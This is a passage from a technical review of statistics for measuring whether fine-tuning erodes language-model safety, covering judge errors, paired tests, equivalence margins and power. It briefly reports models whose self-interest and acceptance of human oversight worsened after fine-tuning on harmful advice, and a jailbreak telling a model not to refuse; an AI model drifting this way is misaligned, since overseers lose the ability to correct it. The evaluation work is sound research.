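The difference was less clear on a second arithmetic task, at 7.7 points with a standard deviation of 3.4 and an interval from −0.7 to 16.1. When Lu and colleagues changed the text later in pretraining, the difference shrank to 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5. Its interval, −8.2 to 14.2, is compatible with no effect or with a large one. These figures are for refusals, which the team detected from set phrases. A classifier that looked for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the versions.

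### How far results from small models carry

Much of this evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, mainly because repeated pretraining is expensive. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern of correlations at 150 and 300 million parameters, but they had no larger models to test. All their models came from one family of pretraining runs and used one safety-training method. They also varied the seed of the training that teaches refusal, whereas a fine-tuning study varies the seed of training that may weaken it. The correlation of 0.984 may be lower after fine-tuning on new content.

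The few results from larger models suggest variation of a similar size. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on their three harmless tasks with three seeds, and tested them on 240 HarmBench prompts. The final ASR was 75.3% for Mistral (standard deviation 1.3 points, 95% interval ±3.2 points) and 41.0% for Llama (standard deviation 2.5 points, 95% interval ±6.2 points). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The share of harmful responses differed by at most 2.3 points between the seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points.

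A standard deviation of 1 to 4 points between runs is therefore a reasonable guess for a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters when nobody has repeated the training. The spread depends on the model, the data and the rate itself, so this guess is a poor substitute for a second and third run. Even two or three seeds can easily miss that a training recipe occasionally goes badly wrong.

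## How judge errors shift and blur the measured rate

Every rate so far is based on how many responses a judge labelled harmful, and some of the judge's labels are wrong. These errors add random variation to the attack success rate (ASR), which widens its interval. They also usually push the rate in one direction, and adding prompts does not remove that bias.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

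A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If a model's true ASR is *p*, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the true ASR is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The observed rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Almost three-quarters of the responses the judge labels harmful are harmless.

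The judge overstates the rate here because 98% of the responses are harmless, so nearly every mistake raises it. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake balance only at a true ASR of 33%. The judge overstates rates below 33% and understates rates above it. Safety-trained starting models are usually well below 33%.

The binomial formula already includes random judge error, such as the inconsistent labels from Larsen's judge. On 330 prompts, a perfect judge would give 2.0% ± 1.5 points and this one gives 6.7% ± 2.7. With 10,000 prompts, this judge would give 6.7% ± 0.5, a narrower interval that still excludes the true 2.0%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate on 1,000 responses in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. At all but a few of the 21 true rates they tried, the uncorrected 95% interval almost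 never contained the true rate.

### Why the errors need not cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same both times. If they are, the false-positive rate does mostly drop out of the subtraction:

observed rise = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rise.

The judge above would show a true rise of 10 points as 8.5, and would on average show no rise when there was none. But fine-tuning changes the style, length and coherence of a model's responses, and any of these can change how often the judge errs.

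Suppose a model's true ASR is 5% both before and after fine-tuning. The judge's sensitivity stays at 90%, but its false-positive rate rises from 2% on the starting model's polite refusals to 10% on the fine-tuned model's blunter text. The observed rate then rises from 6.4% to 14.0%, or from about 21 harmful labels in 330 to about 46. This difference would be highly significant in a standard test, even though the true ASR did not change.

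Judge errors can also hide a loss of safety. If the true harmfulness rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%, and its false-positive rate stays at 2%, the observed rate rises only from 6.4% to 6.8%.

Kaplan checks his method by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. This tests random noise well, but it can't reveal a bias that appears only when the model's style changes. His finding that the judge adds less noise than the model doesn't rule out such a bias either.

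A response's style can affect how judges rate its safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. A fine-tuned model that stops apologising might therefore look less safe even when it still gives no help.

Incoherent text distorts the measured rate more. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes models fine-tuned on ARC, a set of school science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models also answered harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of responses labelled harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. With 1,840 prompts, sampling error on the second figure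 is only about ±2 points, so a reader who looked only at error bars would see overwhelming evidence that the model's safety had eroded.

The team did not label these responses by hand, so nobody knows how much of the 29-point rise is real. They recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, alongside every safety score. High perplexity suggests that the judge may be scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

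Human labels exist for the earlier comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. The automated judge's labels gave clearly different ASRs of 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude. Human reviewers put the rates at 8% and 10%, and Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.38 for that gap. If the judge missed no harmful responses, it wrongly flagged about 5% of o1's harmless responses and 12% of Claude's. This difference in false-positive rates accounts for most of o1's apparent safety advantage.

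### How much judges disagree

Beyer and colleagues also ran a much larger comparison of two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier (based on Llama 2 13B) and StrongREJECT's (based on Gemma 2B). They ran ten attacks against 25 models, using 300 HarmBench prompts, and had both judges label all 5,269,564 responses.

StrongREJECT's judge gave lower attack success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, whereas a constant gap would do little harm to comparisons. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, a situation close to that of a fine-tuning study.

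The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. It also counted a prompt as harmful if at least one of its responses was judged harmful, which magnifies false positives, so the gaps would probably be smaller with one response per prompt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds human labels for 6,642 responses to HarmBench prompts, from four models under five attacks. The accuracy of four judges varied with the model, the attack and the topic, and on average was only slightly better than chance. This average understates their accuracy on ordinary benchmark runs, because the labelled set contained only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, and so left out the many plain refusals that are easy to label.

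### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one:

corrected ASR = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, the corrected rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language model judges.

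The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Dividing by *J* scales up the error bar as well as the estimate, so the corrected rate is very uncertain when the judge is poor.

A simpler correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful labels that are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it, as do Chang and colleagues. This method needs labels only for flagged responses, but it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. Precision also depends on the true rate. With the same error rates, the judge in the example has a precision of 27% when the true ASR is 2% and 89% when it is 30%. Applying the fine-tuned model's precision to the starting model would therefore leave most of the bias.

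### How uncertain the correction is with 100 labels

Researchers estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that people label as well as the judge. The uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which with *q* for the observed rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *s* for the sensitivity is

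[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Here *n* is the number of prompts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set.

Suppose people label 100 responses and find 60 harmless and 40 harmful. The judge wrongly flags 3 of the 60 and catches 36 of the 40, which gives the error rates in the example. The table shows the estimate and its 95% half-width for 330 prompts. The row for 1,000 labels assumes the same 60:40 split.

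| Judge and calibration | True ASR 2% | True ASR 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 20.0 ± 4.3 |
| Imperfect judge, no correction | 6.7 ± 2.7 | 22.0 ± 4.5 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 2.0 ± 3.2 | 20.0 ± 5.3 |
| Corrected, 1,000 labels | 2.0 ± 3.8 | 20.0 ± 5.6 |
| Corrected, 100 labels | 2.0 ± 7.1 | 20.0 ± 7.7 |

With 100 labels, the interval for the safer model runs from zero to about 9%. Lee and colleagues' adjusted formula for small samples gives a similar upper limit of about 8%. About 80% of the variance comes from the 60 harmless responses. Three false positives in 60 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 1.7% to 13.7%. A rate of 1.7% would give a corrected ASR of 5.7%, and any rate above 6.7% would make the corrected ASR negative. Testing an unlimited number of prompts would narrow the interval's half-width only from 7.1 to 6.4 points.

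Negative estimates are common in this situation. In the example, about three in ten calibration and test samples would produce one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to film and product recommendations. It estimates one of the error rates from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates are below zero. Researchers normally set such estimates to zero, but the interval still shows how uncertain the rate is.

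Resampling is an alternative to the variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it with a judge that decides whether two peer-review comments make the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. Each of 10,000 repetitions resampled the test data, drew new error rates from binomial distributions with those proportions, and recalculated the corrected rate. The interval was the middle 95% of the results.

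### Testing against a safety limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's true ASR is below a fixed limit, also using a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels. The test first converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. For a limit of 10%, that is 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. It then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in both sets of labels, and the model passes only if its observed rate is below the lowered threshold.

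With 330 prompts and the same 100 labels, the threshold drops from 13.5% to 8.3%. The model with an observed rate of 6.7% passes, so a researcher can say with 95% confidence that its true ASR is below 10%. If the error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 10.4%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate them the "oracle gap".

For a limit of 5%, the threshold is only 4.1%. Even a model that never gave a harmful response would usually fail, because the judge would flag about 5% of its refusals. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, which makes the test less suitable for very safe starting models.

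### One calibration set or two

Calibrating the judge separately for each model doubles the labelling work and adds noise. If the two models in the table each had their own 100 labels, the estimated rise of 18 points would have a half-width of about 10.5 points, treating the measurements as independent. Lee and colleagues show that one calibration set works for both models if the judge's error rates are the same for each.

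If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, using the same error rates to correct both can be worse than no correction. In the earlier example, the true rate did not change, but the observed rate rose by 7.6 points. Correcting both observed rates with the judge's error rates for the starting model would increase this false rise to 8.6 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case in which a judge labeled answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting each model's score separately gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.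 The judge's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so its labels carried very little information about whether those answers were correct.

Fiedler gets better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate on the labelled responses + *λ* × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones).

The weight *λ* depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones. If they track poorly, *λ* is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, which keeps the error from becoming very large. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value. Lee and colleagues object that this kind of estimate is biased if the labelled responses have a different true rate from the rest. A fine-tuning study can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of each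 model's responses.

### When to skip the judge

At low rates, human labels alone can be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen responses from a model with a true ASR of 2%. The rate estimated from these labels alone has a standard error of 1.4 points. Using the same labels to correct the example judge gives a standard error of 2.6 points, even with unlimited judged responses. The correction is more precise only when the true ASR is above about 8%.

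A person can often read the responses to a few hundred prompts. The example judge flags about 22 of 330 responses, and a person who checked those 22 would remove about 16 false positives. The judge would miss less than one harmful response on average, but the person would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged responses because fine-tuning may have reduced the judge's sensitivity. This approach doesn't scale to a study like that of Fraser and colleagues, whose 150 checkpoints produced 66,000 responses per round of testing. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for every new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a judge that fails badly on one model, but too few to correct a rate to within a few percentage points.

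Human labels contain errors too. Two members of Chang and colleagues' team independently labelled the same 1,200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement on refusals was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with the judge's. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it and makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In a study comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, labellers also shouldn't know which responses came from the fine-tuned version.

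## Testing whether fine-tuning raised the rate

A rise in the measured attack success rate (ASR) is evidence of erosion only if chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. Several standard tests estimate how often chance would do so, but on the same data one test can give a p-value below 0.05 and another a p-value above it. The most useful tests compare the original and fine-tuned models prompt by prompt.

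Suppose a researcher gives the same 330 prompts to a starting model and a fine-tuned one and collects one response per prompt from each model. In the table, a model "answers" a prompt if the judge labels its response harmful.

| | Fine-tuned model answers | Fine-tuned model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model answers | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Starting model refuses | 16 | 301 | 317 |
| Total | 24 | 306 | 330 |

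The ASR rises from 3.9% to 7.3%, or by 3.3 percentage points.

### Tests that use only the two rates

The *unpaired two-proportion test* treats the two runs as if each had used its own random set of 330 prompts. If fine-tuning changed nothing, both models share one true rate, and the best estimate of it is the pooled rate, 37 harmful responses out of 660, or 5.6%. The standard error of the difference is then

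√(0.056 × 0.944 × (1/330 + 1/330)) = 1.79 points.

The rise is 3.33/1.79 = 1.86 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.063.

This test relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when counts are low. *Fisher's exact test* does not use this approximation. It holds the total number of harmful responses fixed at 37 and calculates the probability that a random division of them between the two models would be at least as uneven as 13 to 24. This probability is the p-value, which here is 0.089.

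Fisher's test never exceeds its stated rate of false alarms, but it is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it are too wide, especially on small benchmarks. They prefer to draw random values from each model's Beta posterior and subtract one model's values from the other's. In the example, this gives a probability of about 97% that the fine-tuned model's true rate is higher.

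Checking whether the two 95% intervals overlap, as many readers do, is a poor substitute for the test. For a larger rise, from 33 harmful responses in 330 to 51, the Wilson intervals overlap, running from 7.2% to 13.7% and from 12.0% to 19.7%, yet the unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.036. Two equally wide intervals separate only when the rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors of a single rate apart. In the test, the difference is significant at the 5% level once the gap reaches 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 of these standard errors, because two independent errors are unlikely to be large at the same time and in the directions that close the gap. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level.

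Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, but intervals that don't overlap do imply one, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, points out. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking 84% intervals for overlap comes closest to reproducing a test at the 5% level. Neither method takes into account that both models were given the same prompts.

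### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Some requests are hard for almost any model to refuse. If a test set happens to contain many of them, both ASRs go up, and the difference between them changes much less. Miller recommends a standard error that takes this into account:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁SE₂).

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and *r* is the correlation between the two models' labels across prompts. In the example, the standard errors are 1.07 and 1.43 points and *r* is 0.42, so the paired standard error is 1.38 points, compared with 1.79 unpaired. The 95% interval for the rise runs from 0.6 to 6.0 points, and the p-value is 0.016.

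If the two models have equal standard errors, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a share equal to *r*. Miller's example uses a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half. Pairing only requires keeping the label for every prompt.

With one label per prompt, all the information about the direction of the change comes from the *discordant prompts*, those that one model refuses and the other answers. The example has 21 of them, because fine-tuning turned 16 refusals into answers and 5 answers into refusals. The other 309 prompts got the same label twice.

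*McNemar's exact test* treats each discordant prompt as a fair coin toss, because either direction of change is equally likely if the true rate hasn't changed. The probability of 5 or fewer tails in 21 tosses is 0.0133. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.027.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes leaving out the doubling, because someone who has modified a model usually wants to know only whether it got worse. This is reasonable if the researcher commits to it before seeing the results. It also means giving up any claim that fine-tuning made the model safer, although fine-tuning sometimes does make models safer.

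The exact test is conservative too. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false alarm rates of five tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%. The version with a normal approximation averaged 4.3%. Its rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

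Their preferred compromise is the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in any scenario they tested. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, giving an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. The mid-p version seems the better default for a safety test, because an overcautious test mostly errs by missing real erosion of safety.

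Here are the two-sided p-values for the example:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.089 |
| Unpaired two-proportion test | 0.063 |
| McNemar's exact test | 0.027 |
| McNemar's test, mid-p version | 0.017 |
| Paired difference, normal approximation | 0.016 |

Software doesn't always use the best version of McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that runs the exact test on fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a normal approximation with a continuity correction on 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both, because the exact test is too cautious and the correction makes the approximation just as cautious.

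McNemar's test requires one label per prompt from each model. A researcher who collects several responses per prompt should average the labels for each prompt and apply Miller's formula to the differences between the two models. Another option is a permutation test, which evalci includes. It randomly flips the signs of the prompts' differences thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If prompts in the same category tend to change in the same direction, the researcher should flip whole categories together, because both McNemar's test and the simple permutation test assume independent prompts.

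### When the starting model answers nothing

Many starting models refuse every prompt in the test. Each prompt that gets a harmful response from the fine-tuned model is then discordant, and every discordant prompt is a change from refusal to harm. McNemar's exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031 with six discordant prompts and 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063 with five. On 330 prompts, the harmful response rate must therefore rise from zero to at least 1.8%, or six prompts, for the increase to be significant at the 0.05 level.

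The number of prompts doesn't enter the calculation, so six new harmful responses are significant whether the test has 100 prompts or 1,000. Pairing doesn't help here because a model that refuses everything provides no information about which requests are hard. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives almost the same values on 330 prompts.

With counts this low, the choice of test can decide whether an increase is statistically significant. The mid-p version and the one-sided exact test need five harmful responses, and the normal approximation needs only four. A researcher who picks the test after seeing the count can often get the preferred answer. The judge's accuracy matters just as much, since mislabelling one refusal as harmful can turn a count of five into six. Reading six responses takes a few minutes, and researchers should do it before reporting such a result.

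### From one checkpoint to a training recipe

A significant McNemar result is evidence about one checkpoint and one set of responses, not about the recipe.

To test a recipe, the researcher has to train several times. Let *d* be the average rise over *R* runs, *s* the standard deviation of those rises, and

*t* = *d* / (*s*/√*R*),

which the researcher compares with the t distribution with *R* − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose three runs raise the number of harmful responses in 330 by 11, 5 and 17. The average is 11, or 3.3 points, and *s* is 6. Then *t* = 3.18 and the p-value is 0.087, even though the rate rose every time. If two more runs give rises of 8 and 14, the average stays at 11, but *t* increases to 5.19 and the p-value drops to 0.007.

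A cruder test counts only whether the harmfulness rate rose or fell in each run. Under the null hypothesis that the recipe has no effect on safety, five rises in five runs give a two-sided p-value of 0.063, so getting below 0.05 takes six rises in six runs. The calculation is the same as for the starting model that answers none of the prompts, with runs in place of prompts.

Like the interval over training runs, the t-test does not account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. To make a claim about the recipe that extends to harmful requests beyond the test set, the researcher can average each prompt's change over the runs and calculate the standard error of those averages across prompts. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of this standard error and the one across runs. In the example with five runs, the standard error across runs is 0.64 points.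 If the standard error across prompts were 1.1 points, the combined value would be about 1.3, and the rise of 3.3 points would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. This method is slightly too cautious because it counts some response noise twice. Putting the discordant prompts from all five runs into one McNemar test would understate the uncertainty, because it treats five results for one prompt as results from five independent prompts.

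### A claim that needs two significant differences

The published comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet called o1 a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. That claim holds only if both differences are real. When Beyer and colleagues re-analyzed the results, the difference was significant on the harmful prompts (StrongREJECT) but not on the harmless ones (XSTest, p ≈ 0.12). They conclude that these two public test sets don't support the claim on their own, but they consider the original paper's findings sound because it also used larger internal test sets.

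Only totals were available, so the tests had to be unpaired. A paired test might have reversed the result on XSTest, where o1 got 18 prompts wrong and Claude got 28 wrong. Such a test uses only the discordant prompts, those that exactly one model got wrong. If Claude failed on all 18 prompts that o1 failed on, there were 10 discordant prompts, all in o1's favour, and McNemar's exact p-value would be 0.002. If the two models never failed on the same prompt, there were 46, split 28 to 18, and the p-value would be about 0.18. The result would be significant with up to 20 discordant prompts. Publishing the label for each prompt would have made the paired test possible.

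Papers that propose a defence against erosion often make a similar two-part claim, that the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. This claim is only as well supported as the weaker of the two results.

### Why a non-significant rise doesn't show that safety survived

A test may find no significant rise because it used too few prompts. Suppose a study with 330 prompts finds 7 new harmful responses and 5 that disappeared, for a rise of 0.6 points and a McNemar p-value of 0.77. Another study, with 100 prompts, finds 3 new ones and 2 that disappeared, for a rise of 1 point and a p-value of 1.0. The second study provides weaker evidence against a large rise, despite its higher p-value. Its results are compatible with a true rise of almost 5 points, while the first study's results make anything above about 2.3 points unlikely.

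Showing that safety survived requires a different test, called an *equivalence test*. The researcher first declares a margin *m*, the largest change that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level. One tries to rule out a rise of *m* or more, and the other a fall of *m* or more. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% level.

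In the larger study, the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.3 points, which is within the 3-point margin, so the model passes. In the smaller study, it runs from −2.7 to 4.7, so the model fails. A *non-inferiority test* checks only the upper limit, which is usually enough in safety work because few people would object to a model that became safer. Here, it gives each model the same result as before.

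Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. If they see an upper limit of 2.3 points and then choose a margin of 2.5, they haven't tested anything. The margin should also suit the starting rate. A margin of 3 points might be fine for a model that starts at 30%, but a model that starts at 1% could pass after its ASR had tripled.

The normal formula fails here as it does for a single rate. If no prompt is discordant, its interval for the change has zero width, and the model passes at any margin. The Tango interval, the paired counterpart of Wilson's, avoids this. With no discordant prompts in 330, it runs from −1.15 to 1.15 points.

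A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compares language models on puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four models, but each gap was under 5 points, well inside the declared equivalence margin of 10. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for a model that refuses nearly everything.

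Declared margins seem to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, leaves its performance essentially unchanged. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with per-item results for the tasks in question. Singh also shows that many answers can change while the overall score barely does. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 maths problems, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across 1,707 comparisons in public data, the share of changed items was typically about five times the net difference.

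Singh's formula underestimates the number of problems needed to show that those two versions are equivalent within 2 points, which it puts at 2,730. With that many problems, the test has 80% power against each of the two limits but only about a 60% probability of passing both. Raising that probability to 80% takes about 39% more problems. The formula is correct for a non-inferiority test, which has one limit.

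*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full procedure, although it changes how a model runs rather than its weights. It tests whether models that send each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks refuse less reliably when they use fewer experts to save time. The comparison used 472 harmful prompts from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, exact McNemar tests, Tango intervals and an equivalence margin of 3 points. Under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, one model's ASR rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on a knowledge test fell by less than two points, so checking accuracy alone would have missed this increase.

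They also reran the unmodified models with the prompts in shuffled order. In 84 such comparisons, the ASR changed by up to 2.75 points, even though decoding was greedy. A margin of 3 points is therefore about the smallest their setup allows. Their remedy, which uses all the experts at the start of each response, left a rise of 0.6 to 2.6 points on 889 new requests. It passed a non-inferiority test on two of the three models.

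### An instrument for detecting disposition drift

Kaplan's instrument, from October 2026, is the most complete attempt to apply these ideas to fine-tuning. It measures "disposition drift", his term for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. The tests for self-interest and oversight each have 30 questions, with six wordings per question. A third test uses 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. Every comparison pairs answers to the same question, and the intervals come from resampling whole questions, so that the six wordings of a question aren't treated as independent evidence.

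Kaplan compared each of 40 model configurations with itself, which serves as a *null test*. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero in about 2 of the 40 cases. It excluded zero in 2 cases for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. The test is easy to run, and it would reveal error bars that are much too narrow.

He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

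| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Llama (has no reasoning mode) | – | – | −18.6 | −30.6 |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged. The 90% interval for the change was −2.9 to 0.9 points, and a second training seed gave −4.3 to 0.0. Both are within the ±5 points that Kaplan used as a reference. But with reasoning switched off, the same weights were 30 points worse. An equivalence result applies only to the settings tested, and operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

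Kaplan reports the other null results well. With reasoning off and 25% harmful data, the drop of 4.7 points was not significant, but the interval reached −9.2, so he reports that he can't rule out a drift of 5 points, where most papers would have reported no effect.

Kaplan's study has weaknesses as a model for fine-tuning studies. Kaplan did not set the ±5-point reference before taking the measurements. Some of the comparisons with reasoning turned on used different servers, which could shift a result by up to about 3 points, and the intervals don't account for this. With 35 harmful requests, the test can reliably detect only changes of 11 points or more.

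Kaplan also uses the model trained on correct advice as the reference for the one trained on harmful advice. This comparison isolates the effect of the harmful content, but it misses any damage that both kinds of training do. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower after training on correct advice than before any fine-tuning, and Qwen's, with reasoning off, was 31 points lower. Kaplan labels these findings exploratory. A study of erosion needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model, and preferably also with a benign fine-tune.

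### Many models, benchmarks and categories

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested seven models with three versions of each prompt. If nothing had changed and the 21 tests were independent, that chance would be up to 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

*Holm's correction* keeps that overall chance at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All the p-values before it are significant. The method is valid even if the tests are related, as they are when two benchmarks share prompts.

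The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It compares the *k*-th smallest of the *m* p-values with 0.05*k*/*m*, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. It assumes the tests are independent or positively related. The table applies both corrections to six imaginary benchmarks.

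| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.027 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.048 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the rises are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a claim that names particular models or benchmarks, because each named result must be reliable by itself. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening, such as deciding which of 50 fine-tuned models to examine more closely, because missing a damaged model is worse than checking a sound one.

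The correction should cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas reanalysed the accuracy of nine models on MMLU. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with more than 14,000 questions. Chandrahas had only the published totals, so the tests were unpaired. Paired tests might have separated more of the neighbours.

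Small samples limit tests of single categories most. In a SORRY-Bench category, the strongest possible result is that fine-tuning turns all ten refusals into answers, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.002. Holm's first threshold for 44 categories is 0.0011, so no category can pass. HEx-PHI is a little better, with ten categories of 30 prompts each. A HEx-PHI category can pass with nine new harmful responses and no reversals.

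One way to avoid this problem is to use the first test only to choose a category, then test that category again on new prompts. Kaplan did this with self-interest. In a preliminary run over seven tendencies, the overall score barely moved, but self-interest fell by about 18 points. He wrote new questions for it, and on those it fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of seven measured changes is usually due partly to chance. The 95% interval for the new drop ran from 8 to 17 points. It needed no correction for the other six tendencies, since he had chosen self-interest before writing the new questions.

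## How large a rise must be to be detected, and how to plan for it

With 330 prompts and one response to each, a before-and-after study can usually detect a rise in the attack success rate (ASR) of about 4 percentage points if the starting model's rate is 1%, 6 points if it is 5%, and 10 points if it is 30%. Here and below, the *smallest detectable rise* is the smallest one that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power. Comparing the models prompt by prompt makes it smaller, and differences between training runs make it larger.

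### The basic calculation

A two-sided test calls a rise significant when the measured rise is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true rise is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one will fall short of that threshold half the time. To clear it in 80% of studies, the true rise must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

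smallest detectable rise = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE.

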